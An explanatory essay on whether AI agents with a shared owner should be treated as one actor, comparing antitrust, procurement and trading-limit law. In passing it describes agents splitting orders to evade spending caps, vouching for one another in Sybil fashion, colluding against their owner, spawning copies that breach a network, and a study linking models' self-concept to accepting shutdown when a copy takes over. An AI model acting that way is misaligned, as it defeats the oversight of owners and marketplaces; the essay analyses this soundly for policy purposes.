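# Should AI agents that share an owner be treated as a single actor for trust and oversight?

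## What it means to count several agents as one actor

An AI agent is a computer system that plans and takes actions to complete a task, whereas a plain chatbot only answers questions. Most of today's agents are built around a large language model, the kind of text-producing system behind ChatGPT and Claude. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the agent's work as a loop. The model plans a step, the software around it carries it out (a search, a payment, a change to a file), the model takes in the outcome, and the loop starts again. A person may approve some of these steps, or none.

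Because AI agents act with little supervision, the people who deal with them want checks such as spending caps, reliability ratings and activity logs. These checks are easiest to apply to each agent separately, but a company that runs many agents can then have them split a large purchase to stay under their individual caps, or give one another good ratings. The obvious remedy is single-actor treatment, which means counting agents with the same owner as one for a stated purpose. Whether that is fair, or even useful, depends on the purpose and on what the agents share besides their owner.

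### Owners, developers and users

"Owner" here means the person or organisation that runs an agent, can change or stop it, and benefits from what it does. The developer is the organisation that trained the model the agent runs on. The user is whoever gives the agent its task. If a furniture chain rents a model from OpenAI to run a purchasing agent, the chain is the owner, OpenAI is the developer, and the employee who asks the agent to order 400 office chairs is the user. Co-owned agents are two or more agents with the same owner.

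As Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the European Union's AI Act uses slightly different categories: providers of general-purpose models, providers of systems built on those models, and deployers. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, so this is the category closest to the owner. The model provider generally has more technical expertise, while the deployer is better placed to know what the system is doing and where. The deployer is also better placed to count its agents, because a model provider can see that 20 agents use its model through one account but not that the same company runs ten more on a rival's model.

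Companies mostly come to run many agents by buying them. Salesforce's *Multi-Agent Adoption to Double by 2027 in the UK* puts the average at 13 agents per organisation, from a survey of 100 IT leaders at British organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Only 27% of the agents were custom-built in-house; the rest came ready-made or inside other business software. The worldwide average in the same survey was 12, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026). (Salesforce sells software for connecting agents, so it has an interest in these numbers.)

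Agents can also start other agents. Reid and colleagues note that commercial coding agents already launch "worker" agents to do parts of a job in parallel. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites Kimi K2.5, a language model that can direct up to 100 sub-agents. So the number of agents an owner has may change from one minute to the next without the owner deciding anything.

### The example: 20 purchasing agents

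Suppose a company runs 20 purchasing agents on an online marketplace. Each agent may spend up to $10,000 without human review. Each may also rate sellers and other agents, and everyone on the marketplace can see the ratings.

If the company needs machinery worth $60,000 and each agent has a $10,000 ceiling, a single agent would have to stop and wait for a person, but six agents could buy $10,000 worth each without stopping. The company could also add a new agent with no track record and have several of its other agents rate it as reliable. Neither case requires a plan to cheat. An agent with a large order may pass whatever exceeds its ceiling to the next agent because that gets the order done.

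### Four relations that are easy to confuse

Saying that several agents are "really the same" can mean that they share an owner, a model, or instructions, or that they can communicate with each other. Any one of these can be true without the others.

If we know who owns the agents, we know who can stop them and who gains from them, but very little about how they behave. For example, half of the company's 20 agents might come from one supplier and work for the head office, while the other half might have been built by a factory abroad on a different model, with different instructions and no files in common with the first half.

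Agents that share a model may have different owners, as when two competitors rent the same model from the same developer. The competitors' agents will tend to have the same blind spots, as Reid and colleagues point out, so they can make the same mistake without any contact with each other. For this reason it helps to speak of instances. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent instance as the model and its supporting software as set up for a particular user, with its own history, tools and memory. Two instances of one model can serve different users and behave differently, and Chan and colleagues conclude that they may deserve different treatment.

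*The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) tested whether five openly available models would treat their own copies as themselves. Hao and Ho told each model about another deployment, running elsewhere with the same parameters, context, objective and preferences, and asked whether it was the same "I". Fewer than 1% of the responses said yes. They then trained versions of the models on 1,200 short dialogues that only defined what "I" refers to. Versions trained to identify with their parameters accepted the copy as themselves in 70% of responses, compared with 80% for those trained to identify with their goal and 83% for those trained to identify with their preferences. The figure stayed at 0% for versions trained to identify with the single running process.

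The training also changed what the models chose. The versions that identified with their parameters approved their own shutdown 74% of the time when an identical copy would take over the work, and 18% of the time when an unrelated model would. These are choices in written scenarios, and nobody has shown from them that such models would cover for each other in a market. Still, the result counts against assuming that agents running the same model are the same actor. It also means that a developer could train models in a way that makes this assumption more accurate, perhaps without intending to.

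Agents can share instructions without sharing an owner or a model. Two strangers can copy the same published prompt ("buy at the lowest price, never pay in advance") and run it on different models. Shared instructions also do not guarantee shared goals. According to Arbel and colleagues, the goals an agent actually pursues depend on its training, the provider's standing instructions, the user's request and the situation it meets, and these influences can conflict.

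Last, agents can share a channel. Reid and colleagues use the word "link" for any route by which one agent affects another, such as a message, a call from one program to another, or a file that one writes and the other reads. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent that haggle over a price have a link and perhaps nothing else in common. It is also common for agents to have the same owner but no designed connection. Salesforce found that 51% of the agents in its British survey worked in isolated silos. Such agents may still be connected in ways nobody designed. Reid and colleagues observe that agents serving different people in one organisation can interact through shared documents, calendars or code, and the marketplace ratings in the example could connect agents in the same way.

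### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues, three scholars of law and philosophy, begin with a story about a householder who lets an AI agent speed up the home internet connection. The agent launches 17 copies of itself and brings in several other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI comes to the house because something in the group got into a defence contractor's network. The scholars argue that asking how many AI actors there were is really asking two questions.

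Thin identity connects an action to the human or company behind it, much like the rule that banks must know who their customers are. Chan and colleagues call the technical side "identity binding", which means confirming a legal identity and then linking it to an agent or its actions, as a number plate links a car to a registered person. The identity need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and disclose it only when, say, a court asks.

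Thick identity concerns which AI entity acted. An entity here is something with stable and coherent goals of its own, so the number of entities depends on their goals. Arbel and colleagues explain this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Suppose Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, and the law has to treat them as two actors. But if each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will happily confess to everything Betty did, or transfer her savings to Betty before a court can seize them. The law then has to treat the twins as one actor and punish both.

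Arbel and colleagues argue that the thick question matters even if there is always an owner to blame. They give the example of an employee who goes on a murderous rampage at work. Holding the employer liable may be right, but nobody would want that to be the only option, since the employer often could not have foreseen or prevented the attack. They expect agents to put owners in the same position, and propose AI-run corporations as a way to make agents answerable. The older view, which they attribute to the legal scholar Jack Balkin, is that the law's key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings. The disagreement depends on whether penalties aimed at an agent would change what it does. Even if they would, someone has to find the agent first, and Arbel and colleagues concede that behaviour is a poor guide, because two instances can act alike while pursuing different goals,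 or act differently in pursuit of the same one.

The 20 purchasing agents share one thin identity, the company, because it owns them all. Common ownership doesn't determine how many thick identities they have, which could be anywhere from one to 20. A thick identity based on shared goals might even include a supplier's agent and leave out half of the company's own.

### Five purposes

People who ask whether co-owned agents are "one actor" usually have a particular use in mind. There are at least five.

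Companies that sell access to language models already set usage limits by owner. OpenAI's rate limits, which restrict how many requests a customer can make in a given time, apply per organisation and per project, not per user. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes monthly spending limits and request limits for the whole organisation, set partly to prevent misuse. The organisation can then set limits for its workspaces. Starting 20 agents under one organisation does not raise that organisation's limits.

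One agent *vouches* for another when it gives evidence of the other's reliability through a rating, review or approval. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a malicious agent acquires four identities and uses three of them to report good dealings with the fourth. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many independent parties to gain influence. If the marketplace counts the four identities as one actor, it treats the three reports as that actor's praise of itself.

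*Liability.* If one of the 20 agents orders goods and nobody pays, the seller needs a company to sue and has little reason to care which agent placed the order. But Chan and colleagues note that responsibility could be shared among the employee who used the agent, the managers who reviewed its actions and the corporation.

*Monitoring.* Since 2014, FINRA, which supervises securities brokers in the United States, has required firms to have procedures to look for and prevent patterns of self-trading by a single algorithm or by related ones. In a self-trade, orders from the same firm meet by accident and the security does not really change hands, which can make a market look busier than it is. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 14-28* (2014) treats self-trades between unrelated algorithms in one firm as generally genuine. Firms therefore review related algorithms together, but a common owner does not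 by itself make algorithms related.

*Sanctions.* Suppose a company runs 20 agents on a marketplace, and the marketplace catches one of them posting false ratings. If it suspends only that agent, the company can move the work to the other 19 and lose nothing. If it suspends all 20, it may shut down agents that had no part in the false ratings.

Which agents to count as one actor depends on whether the purpose is to set limits or impose sanctions. Spending limits should cover all of an owner's agents together, because the owner's total spending is at risk. For sanctions, it depends on why the agent misbehaved. If the company told it to, the owner is the right unit. If the cause was a design flaw, Reid and colleagues warn that every instance built from the same specification may carry it, including instances that belong to other companies. It is then sensible to suspend all of those instances,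 but not the owner's agents that were built from other specifications.

When one agent vouches for another, whether they count as one actor or two can depend on who is relying on the vouching. Suppose agent 3 prepares an order and agent 8 checks it against the budget. A company may reasonably want this check, since separation of duties (nobody both starts and approves an important action) is an old safeguard that Reid and colleagues would extend to agents. The company can count agents 3 and 8 as two actors, but a seller who hears agent 8 recommend agent 3 has heard from only one company.

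### Three positions

One possible rule always counts co-owned agents as one actor. The main argument for it is that copying an agent costs almost nothing, so a company can raise any per-agent limit whenever it likes by making more copies. The owner can stop the agents and takes the profit, so it should answer for what they do in total. The rule is also easy to state. But a large company with many unconnected agents would have to work within a limit suited to a one-person business, and it could lose all its agents because one was faulty. The rule would also make one agent's check on another worthless by definition, even inside the company.

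One option is to always count the agents separately. Agents differ in their tools, memory, users and conduct, so a buyer can learn little about one agent from a record that combines 20. Counting them separately keeps blame on the agent at fault. It also works when nobody knows who the owner is, which protects people with good reasons for anonymity; Chan and colleagues list whistleblowing among the activities that identity binding could hinder. But the number of agents can be misleading. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), which deals with agents on blockchains, describes how a single operator can create many agents that look independent, and finds that no current standard guarantees they are distinct.

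One option is a rebuttable presumption, under which agents that share an owner count as one actor for certain purposes unless the owner proves otherwise. The burden of proof falls on the owner because the owner has the logs, the instructions and the list of who can talk to whom. Under FINRA's *5210. Publication of Transactions and Quotations*, algorithms are presumed to be related if they are within the smallest unit of a firm's effective internal controls, not merely within the same firm. In the example, a presumption at that level might group the head office's ten agents together and leave out the factory's ten.

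The weakness of this presumption is that independence between two agents is hard to prove. Evidence that they exchanged no messages isn't enough, because agents with the same model and instructions may act in step without communicating. Even agents running on different models could coordinate through a shared file. The presumption also applies only once someone knows that the agents have the same owner, which a dishonest owner will try to hide.

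## How competition law treats firms under common ownership

Judges have argued since the 1940s about whether companies with the same owner are one actor or several. In cases about liquor, steel tubing and football caps, they had to decide when common ownership makes several parties one, and which rules become looser or stricter when it does. Anyone who wants to treat AI agents with the same owner as one actor will face the same two questions.

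### Why courts have to count

The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, is stricter on firms that act together than on a firm that acts alone. Section 1 bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Cross (2021) explains in *Antitrust Law*, a guide for federal judges, that courts read all three words to mean an agreement between at least two independent parties. A court that finds only one party must therefore reject a Section 1 claim, however harmful the conduct was. Section 2 also applies to a firm acting alone, but only if it monopolises a market or threatens to.

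If the company with 20 purchasing agents instructs all of them to pay no more than $900 a tonne for steel, it is setting a purchasing policy. The steel mill would receive the same 20 offers if the agents worked for 20 rival manufacturers that had agreed on this ceiling, but that agreement would be a buyers' cartel, and the managers responsible could go to prison.

The usual justification for the difference is that a conspiracy removes rivalry between firms that had been pursuing separate interests, whereas a company's own departments were never supposed to compete with each other. A jury can infer an agreement from how the parties dealt with each other, even if nothing was written or spoken. But tacit collusion, in which a few sellers keep prices high by watching and matching one another without exchanging promises, is lawful.

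### Three American decisions

In *Kiefer-Stewart Co. v. Joseph E. Seagram & Sons, Inc.* (1951), the U.S. Supreme Court held that common ownership did not free companies from the antitrust laws, especially when they presented themselves to customers as competitors. The defendants were two affiliated liquor companies, Seagram and Calvert. Seagram refused to supply Indiana wholesalers unless they kept their resale prices below a ceiling. Calvert was at first willing to sell to one wholesaler, Kiefer-Stewart, without this condition, but then backed out, explaining that it had "to go along with Seagram". The Court rejected the companies' argument that they were parts of a single business and so could not conspire, noting that they had presented themselves as competitors.

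A company could escape this rule by turning its subsidiaries into unincorporated divisions, as Seagram did after losing the case. Lawyers generally agreed that a company could not conspire with its own divisions, so the same people could go on making the same decisions without risking liability under Section 1.

The Court abandoned the rule in 1984. *Copperweld Corp. v. Independence Tube Corp*, Collins's teaching edition of the decision, sets out the facts. Copperweld had bought Regal, a maker of steel tubing, and made it a wholly owned subsidiary. A former president of Regal then founded a competitor, Independence Tube, and ordered a tubing mill from the supplier Yoder. Yoder pulled out after Copperweld sent it a letter threatening to take any steps necessary to protect its rights. Another supplier built the mill, but it opened nine months late. A jury found that Copperweld and Regal had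 conspired but Yoder had not, which left only a conspiracy between a parent and its own subsidiary. The trial court tripled the damages to about $7.5 million.

The Court ruled, five to three, that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary could not form such a conspiracy. Chief Justice Burger wrote that a wholly owned subsidiary acts for the benefit of its only shareholder, whether or not anyone has made a formal agreement. This holds even if the parent doesn't supervise it closely, because the parent "may assert full control at any moment" if the subsidiary stops serving its interests. Burger compared the two companies to a team of horses with a single driver. He also noted that Regal had spent four years as an unincorporated division of its previous owner, and that the record showed no meaningful difference between how it operated then and how it operated as a separate corporation.

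Burger admitted that this left a gap, because one large firm can restrain trade as badly as two smaller firms acting together, but Section 1 covers only the two smaller firms. He thought Congress had left it on purpose, because firms would compete less vigorously if a court could review everything they did for reasonableness.

Justice Stevens, dissenting, accepted that nobody expects a company to compete with itself. But he argued that market power is what matters economically, and that the number of actors matters only because of the wording of the statute. If anything, he thought, a single firm with such power is more dangerous than a cartel, since it doesn't have to worry about members breaking ranks. He did not see why two companies should escape Section 1 because "they are controlled by the same godfather", and would have applied it to affiliated companies when their conduct had nothing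 to do with running an integrated business and harmed outsiders badly enough to restrain competition across the market.

Stevens later wrote the U.S. Supreme Court's unanimous opinion in *American Needle, Inc. v. National Football League* (2010), which involved separately owned businesses rather than firms with a common owner. Each of the league's 32 teams owns its name, colours and logo. In 1963 the teams set up a joint company to license these for caps and shirts. In 2000 they voted to let it grant exclusive licences, and it gave Reebok a ten-year licence for all the teams' headwear. American Needle, a cap maker that lost its licence as a result, sued. The league replied that it was a single enterprise for licensing purposes.

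The Court held that the test is whether an agreement joins "independent centers of decisionmaking" that would otherwise be actual or potential competitors. Legal form and a shared name do not settle this. The teams were independent centres because each owned its own trademarks and earned its own profits, and only their agreement stopped a team from licensing its logo separately. It made no difference that they had to cooperate to put on football games. The Court observed that a nut is useless without a bolt, but an agreement between nut makers and bolt makers is still an agreement. The ruling left the lower courts to decide whether the Reebok deal was reasonable and therefore legal.

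Cross offers trial judges a practical test from a leading antitrust treatise. If one party has complete control and can carry out the restraint whatever the other wants, there is probably no agreement in the relevant sense. A chief executive who tells a subordinate what to charge doesn't need the subordinate's consent, but the football league's licensing company did need the teams' votes. The 20 purchasing agents would normally count as one actor under this test, because the company can change an agent's instructions without its consent.

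Under the test, people inside one firm can also count as separate actors. In American Needle, the Court presumed that the parts of a firm act to maximise the firm's profits, but added that in rare cases they act on separate interests and can then conspire. Cross describes one such case, in which a car-parts distributor offered franchises to its own sales staff. The staff negotiated with management over the prices they would pay as franchisees and the prices rival distributors would pay. A federal appeals court found that the staff had a personal stake and could conspire with their employer.

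Another appeals court held that a hospital's doctors could conspire with one another, because they had separate practices, but not with the hospital, because the medical staff acted for it much as its officers would. Whether a court finds one actor or more can therefore depend on which two parties it is considering.

### When the parent owns only part

Copperweld dealt only with wholly owned subsidiaries, and Burger expressly left open how to treat partly owned ones. Steren reports in *Antitrust Byte* that lower courts have since tended to look for common control and common purpose in the facts of each such case, and that a simple majority of the shares does not necessarily amount to control.

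A small stake can also be enough to free firms from having to compete with each other. In a 1975 case that American Needle discusses, an Atlanta bank wanted branches in the suburbs but could legally own only a limited share of each local bank, so it bought the maximum. Friendly parties held much of the remaining stock, and the suburban banks used the Atlanta bank's logo and services under its close supervision. The Court looked at how the arrangement worked and concluded that Section 1 did not require the suburban banks to compete with the Atlanta bank.

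Judges can draw opposite conclusions from such facts. *American Needle Ten Years Later* (Lindsay, 2019) describes a dispute involving four hospitals that had put much of their management under a joint body called Premier. A smaller hospital accused them of organising a boycott against it. The trial court ruled that the four were a single entity. An appeals court reversed two to one, because the hospitals kept their own boards and chief executives and still competed for doctors and patients. The dissenting judge emphasised that Premier controlled their budgets and could remove each hospital's chief executive. When the case came back on other grounds, another judge wrote that the dissent had been right.

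Lindsay reports that in a later case, a court decided that having no common owner was not enough on its own to make a health system and a doctors' clinic separate. American courts therefore treat complete ownership as decisive and decide other cases on the evidence. This makes the rule easy to apply to ordinary subsidiaries but hard to apply elsewhere. A marketplace that handles thousands of agents could treat those wholly owned by the same party as one actor, if it knew who owned them, but it has no judges to weigh the evidence in other cases.

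### The single economic unit in Europe

European law uses different terms. What is now Article 101 of the EU treaty bans anti-competitive agreements between "undertakings", and an undertaking is an economic unit that may include several companies. Parker, the pen maker, sold through subsidiaries in five countries and did not let them supply customers in each other's territories. Viho, a Dutch wholesaler, complained that this divided the European market.

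The European Court of Justice rejected the complaint in *Case C-73/95 P* (1996), known as *Viho*. Subsidiaries that have no real autonomy and carry out their parent's instructions form a single economic unit with the parent, and arrangements inside that unit fall outside the ban. Parker held all the shares in its subsidiaries, and according to Freie Universität Berlin's *Doctrine of the Single Economic Entity*, an area team that Parker appointed controlled their sales targets, margins, cash flow and stocks and issued directives on prices and discounts. Parker had also put an export ban into its contract with Herlitz, an independent distributor in Germany, and the European Commission fined both companies for it.

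In *Akzo Nobel* (2009), the Court of Justice used the same idea to hold a parent company liable for a fine. The Commission had fined companies in the Akzo Nobel group for their part in a cartel in choline chloride, an animal feed additive. It also held the group's top company liable, and that company objected that the Commission had shown no involvement beyond its ownership of the shares. The Court held that when a parent owns all of a subsidiary's shares, the Commission may presume, as a starting point, that the parent has decisive influence over the subsidiary's conduct. The parent is then jointly liable for the fine.

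To rebut the presumption, the parent must use evidence of the economic, organisational and legal links between the companies to show that the subsidiary decided its own conduct on the market. *One Undertaking, Multiple Entities*, a study on the website of the Swedish competition authority, examines the difficulties of proving this. One is that a lack of written orders is weak evidence of independence, since a parent can influence a subsidiary through budgets, appointments or informal requests.

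*Sumal* (2021) established that a subsidiary can be liable for its parent's infringement. Sumal, a Spanish company, had bought two trucks from a Spanish subsidiary of Daimler, which the Commission later fined for its part in a truck makers' cartel. Sumal sued the subsidiary for damages, although the Commission's decision was addressed to the parent. The Court of Justice allowed such claims only if the two companies form an economic unit and the subsidiary's own business has a specific connection with the infringement, for instance because it sells the products the cartel covered. A Daimler subsidiary in an unrelated business would not have to pay. In *Athenian Brewery*, the court accepted that the presumption of decisive influence can also help establish which country's courts may hear a claim.

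### Looser on collusion, stricter on payment

Treating a corporate group as one unit therefore lets its companies make agreements with each other that separate firms could not, but it can also make the parent liable for a subsidiary's violations. Parker could divide up customers among its subsidiaries because the group counted as one unit. Akzo Nobel's parent company was liable for a cartel fine on the same theory. The American decisions mainly show the first effect, since American courts usually require more than share ownership before holding a parent liable for a subsidiary's wrongs.

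A marketplace could create the exemption for AI agents by accident if its rules forbid agents from agreeing with one another to inflate ratings and it then announces that co-owned agents count as one actor. The company with 20 agents could reply that its agents haven't agreed with anyone, because a single actor can't make an agreement with itself. The marketplace would need another rule, against rating yourself, to restore the original protection. A spending limit wouldn't have this problem, because the 20 agents would share one ceiling.

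Writing for the U.S. Supreme Court in Copperweld, Burger accepted the gap in Section 1 partly because other laws covered some of it. The authorities can challenge the acquisition of a subsidiary, and afterwards the whole enterprise remains subject to the rules on monopolisation and unfair competition. People who write rules for agents would have to create similar additional protections themselves.

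The remark in Kiefer-Stewart about companies that present themselves as competitors is also still useful. It no longer determines whether a parent and its subsidiary can conspire, but it helps explain what is wrong when agent 8 publicly recommends agent 3 without mentioning their common owner. Counting the two agents as one for the purpose of vouching would address that problem without anyone having to decide whether they had conspired.

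Copperweld holds only that a parent and its subsidiary are one "for purposes of" Section 1. The same group may face different rules when its subsidiaries bid against each other for a public contract. Whether agents with the same owner count as one actor can also depend on the purpose, and Sumal suggests a middle course for sanctions. If a marketplace catches one of a company's agents posting false ratings of machinery suppliers, it could suspend the company's other machinery agents but not those that buy office chairs.

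### Where agents differ from subsidiaries

Competition law presumes that a subsidiary follows its parent because the parent receives the profits and appoints directors who know it can replace them. An owner has some of the same control over an AI agent, because it writes the agent's instructions and can switch the agent off. But the agent may misread an instruction or, because of its training, pursue a goal its owner never gave it.

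Competition law treats a parent company's subsidiaries as a single actor even when they disobey the parent. Lindsay gives the example of a parent that wants its two subsidiaries to compete with each other. If the subsidiaries' presidents secretly agree not to, they break company policy but not the antitrust laws, because the agreement doesn't bring together independent decision-makers. The test is whether the parent has the power to control the subsidiaries, even if it isn't using that power at the time. By this reasoning, two AI purchasing agents that divided up suppliers against their owner's wishes would still be one actor.

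I would not stretch this very far, one might say on the owner's behalf, and there are good reasons for caution.

Burger's phrase "at any moment" depends on the parent noticing when something goes wrong. The presidents of two subsidiaries need weeks to carry out a plan, and they leave memos and sales figures that the parent can check. Agents can complete hundreds of purchases before anyone at the company opens a log, so an owner that could in principle stop its agents may not be able to do so in time. That is a good reason to hold the owner to a combined limit in advance, but it doesn't justify assuming that the agents did what the owner wanted.

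An agent can also serve the interests of someone other than its owner, which brings it closer to the rare cases in American Needle. Cross describes a shoe importer that cut off a discount retailer after consulting one of its distributors. The importer said the distributor had acted merely as its agent, but the court found that the distributor had its own motive, since it ran competing shops that were losing money to the discounter. A company's purchasing agent would be in a similar position if its developer had trained it to favour the developer's own online shop. When choosing where to buy, the agent would be working for the developer, even though the company owned it.

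Rebuttal works badly for deciding who is liable for an AI agent's actions. If a parent company proves that its subsidiary acted independently, the victim can still collect from the subsidiary's assets. An AI agent normally has no assets of its own, so if its owner could escape liability by proving the agent's independence, the victim would have nobody to sue. The owners of the least controllable agents would also have the best defence. It therefore makes more sense to hold the owner liable whether or not the agent obeyed. Evidence of independence is much more useful for deciding sanctions, because it helps to show which agents should stay in operation.

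The judges in Copperweld decided which conduct courts should examine. They did not measure how often subsidiaries obey their parents, and they treated obedience as close to irrelevant. Their reasoning supports holding an owner answerable for a group of agents, but it is very weak evidence for predicting how those agents will behave.

Minority shareholders own part of a company without controlling it. Large investment funds often own a few percent of several competing airlines or banks. Economists disagree about whether this weakens competition, but courts do not treat airlines as one firm just because they share such an investor, since the fund receives part of their profits but cannot set their fares. Likewise, an investor with small stakes in two companies that run AI purchasing agents controls neither company, so the two companies' agents should be treated as separate actors.

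A contractor might also run agents for ten clients and be able to change or stop all of them, while the clients take the benefit. An owner is usually described as the party that both controls an agent and profits from it, and no one here fits that description exactly. The Atlanta bank case suggests giving a good deal of weight to control. If the worry is that one party could direct many agents at once, the contractor's agents should be monitored together, even though each client should pay its own bills.

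### Rivals that share a pricing tool

Competing firms increasingly get their prices from the same software. The best-known example is RealPage, which sold large American landlords a program that drew on their competitors' data to recommend rents. In November 2025 the US Justice Department settled its civil case against the company. Glad's May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*, lists the terms. RealPage can keep selling the software, but it may use only rental data that is at least twelve months old, may not report rental prices for any area smaller than a state, and must accept a court-appointed monitor.

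In the speech, Daniel Glad, who leads the department's criminal antitrust enforcement, describes these arrangements as a wheel. The software company is the hub, its customers are the spokes, and an agreement among the customers is the rim. Whether there is a cartel depends on the rim. Without one, there are only separate contracts between a supplier and its customers, which courts judge more leniently. Glad considers criminal charges possible where competitors take part with the understanding that their confidential data will help set each other's prices.

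Courts have differed on how much evidence they need of an agreement among competitors. In December 2024 a federal court in Seattle let a price-fixing claim proceed against users of Yardi, another rent-pricing program. Courts in Nevada and New Jersey dismissed similar claims about hotels because the plaintiffs had not alleged an agreement among the hotels. An appeals court upheld the Nevada decision, *Gibson v. Cendyn*, in 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to review it in 2026.

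Hovenkamp, an antitrust scholar, thinks the appeals court was wrong. He argues that software that only collects and returns market data creates an information exchange, which is often lawful. The arrangement becomes a price-fixing conspiracy once each customer commits to charging the recommended price, even if the customers never speak to one another. The hotels in Gibson had made no such commitment, but they followed the recommendations most of the time, and the software could post prices automatically. Hovenkamp and the court disagree about whether steady reliance on a tool can count as a commitment.

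California went further than federal law with AB 325, which amended the state's antitrust statute. Among other things, it forbids a person to distribute a common pricing algorithm while coercing others to adopt the recommended price. Hovenkamp expects that the law would change the outcome of a case like Gibson, and reports that plaintiffs or enforcers have already used it against software that recommends petrol prices and can send them directly to the pumps. In July 2026 the Justice Department settled with Willow Bridge, a property manager that had used RealPage. The settlement restricts both the use of software and direct exchanges of competitive information between landlords.

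Customers of the same pricing tool remain separate firms. Two landlords that use RealPage still own different buildings and keep their own profits, and either could drop the software and undercut the other. They resemble the football teams in American Needle, which remained separate businesses even when one company licensed all their logos. Glad's speech cites the case for this point. If sharing a tool made its users one firm, the law would treat them as incapable of conspiring with one another, and any group of competitors could legalise a cartel by buying the same program.

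By the same reasoning, competitors whose AI agents run on the same model remain separate actors, however similar their agents' offers are. Glad suggests that a language model could itself become the hub if competitors feed it confidential data and know that the data will shape the answers the others receive. He argues that intent "travels with the human decision to contribute to and rely on the ...", so a company cannot excuse itself by saying that the model chose the price.

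Separate algorithms can also learn to keep prices high without anyone exchanging confidential data, as some have done in experiments. The usual view is that this is tacit collusion and therefore lawful. Sethi argues in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* that antitrust law can still prohibit it. According to Sethi, courts tolerate tacit collusion between people because they can't easily tell it from an honest response to the market and have no sensible order to give. But an expert can inspect an algorithm's code or run it in a simulated market, and a court can order a firm to stop using one that punishes rivals for cutting prices. Courts have not adopted this theory. If they did, the owner of 20 agents could still let them all charge the same price, while 20 competing owners might have to show that their agents had not learned to do so together.

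## Legal rules that add related parties together

Cartel law applies to agreements between separate actors, so it rarely covers a company that splits an order among its own subsidiaries, bids twice for one contract or reviews its own products. Regulators handle such cases with other rules, many of which add related parties together whether or not they conspired. Several of these rules treat the parties separately if they prove that they act independently.

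### Two bids from one group

A public authority that invites sealed bids for a bus route relies on the bidders not knowing each other's prices. A corporate group that enters two bids can make one cautious and one aggressive, which gives it an extra chance to win. The European ban on anti-competitive agreements doesn't prevent this, because a parent and the subsidiaries it controls count as a single economic unit.

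To prevent collusion, Italy automatically excluded companies from a tender if one of them controlled another. In *Assitur* (2009), the EU Court of Justice ruled that this went too far. As Lexgo's *Combating collusion between tenderers* explains, Italian law presumed that linked companies knew the contents of each other's bids and gave them no way to prove otherwise. Member states may add their own rules against collusion, but they must let linked bidders produce evidence that there was none. Loyens & Loeff's *No automatic exclusion* suggests that this evidence might include a group's internal policies on independence and confidentiality in tenders.

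*Ecoservice projektai* (2018), a Lithuanian case about waste services, concerned how an authority finds out that bidders are linked. According to Mondaq, related bidders don't have to volunteer their links, but the authority can require them to do so in the tender documents. If the authority has evidence that two bids may not be independent, it has to investigate, and if it finds that the bidders coordinated, it cannot award them the contract.

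The ruling also had the awkward side effect of leading the French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, to stop treating it as unlawful for subsidiaries of one group to submit bids that looked independent but were secretly coordinated. The authority did so in 2020, because the Court had said that such subsidiaries are still one company under competition law.

Procurement law partly closed the gap two years later. ICLR's *Landkreis Aichach-Friedberg v J Sch Omnibusunternehmen and another* (2022) concerns a trader who bid for public bus services both personally and on behalf of a company that the trader managed and wholly owned. EU law lets an authority exclude bidders who have agreed to distort competition. But this ground requires a common intention between at least two different operators, as the law firm De Bandt points out, and a trader and the trader's own company are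 only one. The Court held that the authority must nevertheless refuse both bids if they were not independent, because accepting them would treat the other bidders unequally. Luther's *BayObLG implements the ECJ's landmark decision on parallel participation of bidders* reports that a Bavarian court applied this in January 2023. (Luther is a law firm that acted for a competing bidder.)

The trader counted as one actor under the rule on agreements but still lost under the rule on equal treatment. A marketplace that counts co-owned agents as one actor needs a second rule of that kind.

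In another 2018 case, two syndicates of the Lloyd's of London insurance market had submitted bids signed by the same representative. According to De Bandt's *Functional approach of the Court of Justice with regard to multiple bidding*, an authority must examine whether the link between two bidders actually influenced their bids, and any form of influence is enough to exclude them. A shared signature isn't enough, but a representative adjusting one price after seeing the other would be. Two AI agents that submit their bids through the same software would be in much the same position as the syndicates.

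### Algorithms that trade with each other

Under FINRA's rule on self-trades in securities, algorithms in the same unit of a firm's internal controls count as related until the firm shows otherwise.

FINRA makes this presumption because it expects that algorithms or trading desks in one unit will usually be allowed to communicate, or will have the same supervisors. But firms organise supervision differently, so FINRA lets a firm rebut the presumption by showing that effective information barriers separate the algorithms, that different people manage or supervise them, or that the algorithms operate independently in some other way.

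The consequences of failing are fairly mild. FINRA accepts that isolated self-trades are generally genuine, and asks only for procedures "reasonably designed" to catch a pattern. It sets no volume below which a firm may trade with itself freely. But the securities laws forbid deliberate self-trading to create a false appearance of activity, however the firm arranges its units.

FINRA's *Publication of Transactions and Quotations* also adds conduct together across exchanges. It bans a pattern in which a trader places orders on one side of the market, trades on the other side once prices have reacted, and then cancels the first orders. The ban still applies if the trader splits the pattern between exchanges or acts in concert with other people. A marketplace that watched each agent separately would miss such conduct, since one agent could place the misleading orders and another profit from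 them.

### Limits on large positions

The closest legal parallel to a spending cap on purchasing agents comes from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets. The CFTC limits the position one person may hold in contracts on goods such as sugar or natural gas, so that large speculators don't move the price. A trader could easily evade the limit by opening more accounts, so the CFTC specifies in detail which accounts to combine.

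The federal regulation *Limits on Positions* (eCFR, as of August 2026) requires people to add up the positions in all accounts whose trading they control or in which they own 10% or more. People who act under an express or implied agreement count as a single person, whoever owns the accounts.

An owner can still have a company's positions counted separately if neither knows the other's trading decisions and they use separately developed, independent trading systems. They must have written procedures, including separate physical locations, to keep each from seeing the other's trades. They may not share employees who control trading decisions, or a risk management system that passes one's trades or strategy to the people who make the other's trading decisions. The same conditions apply between the company and any other entity whose positions the owner must add to its own. For example, if company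 A owns 30% of B and controls the trading of C, B must be independent of C as well as A.

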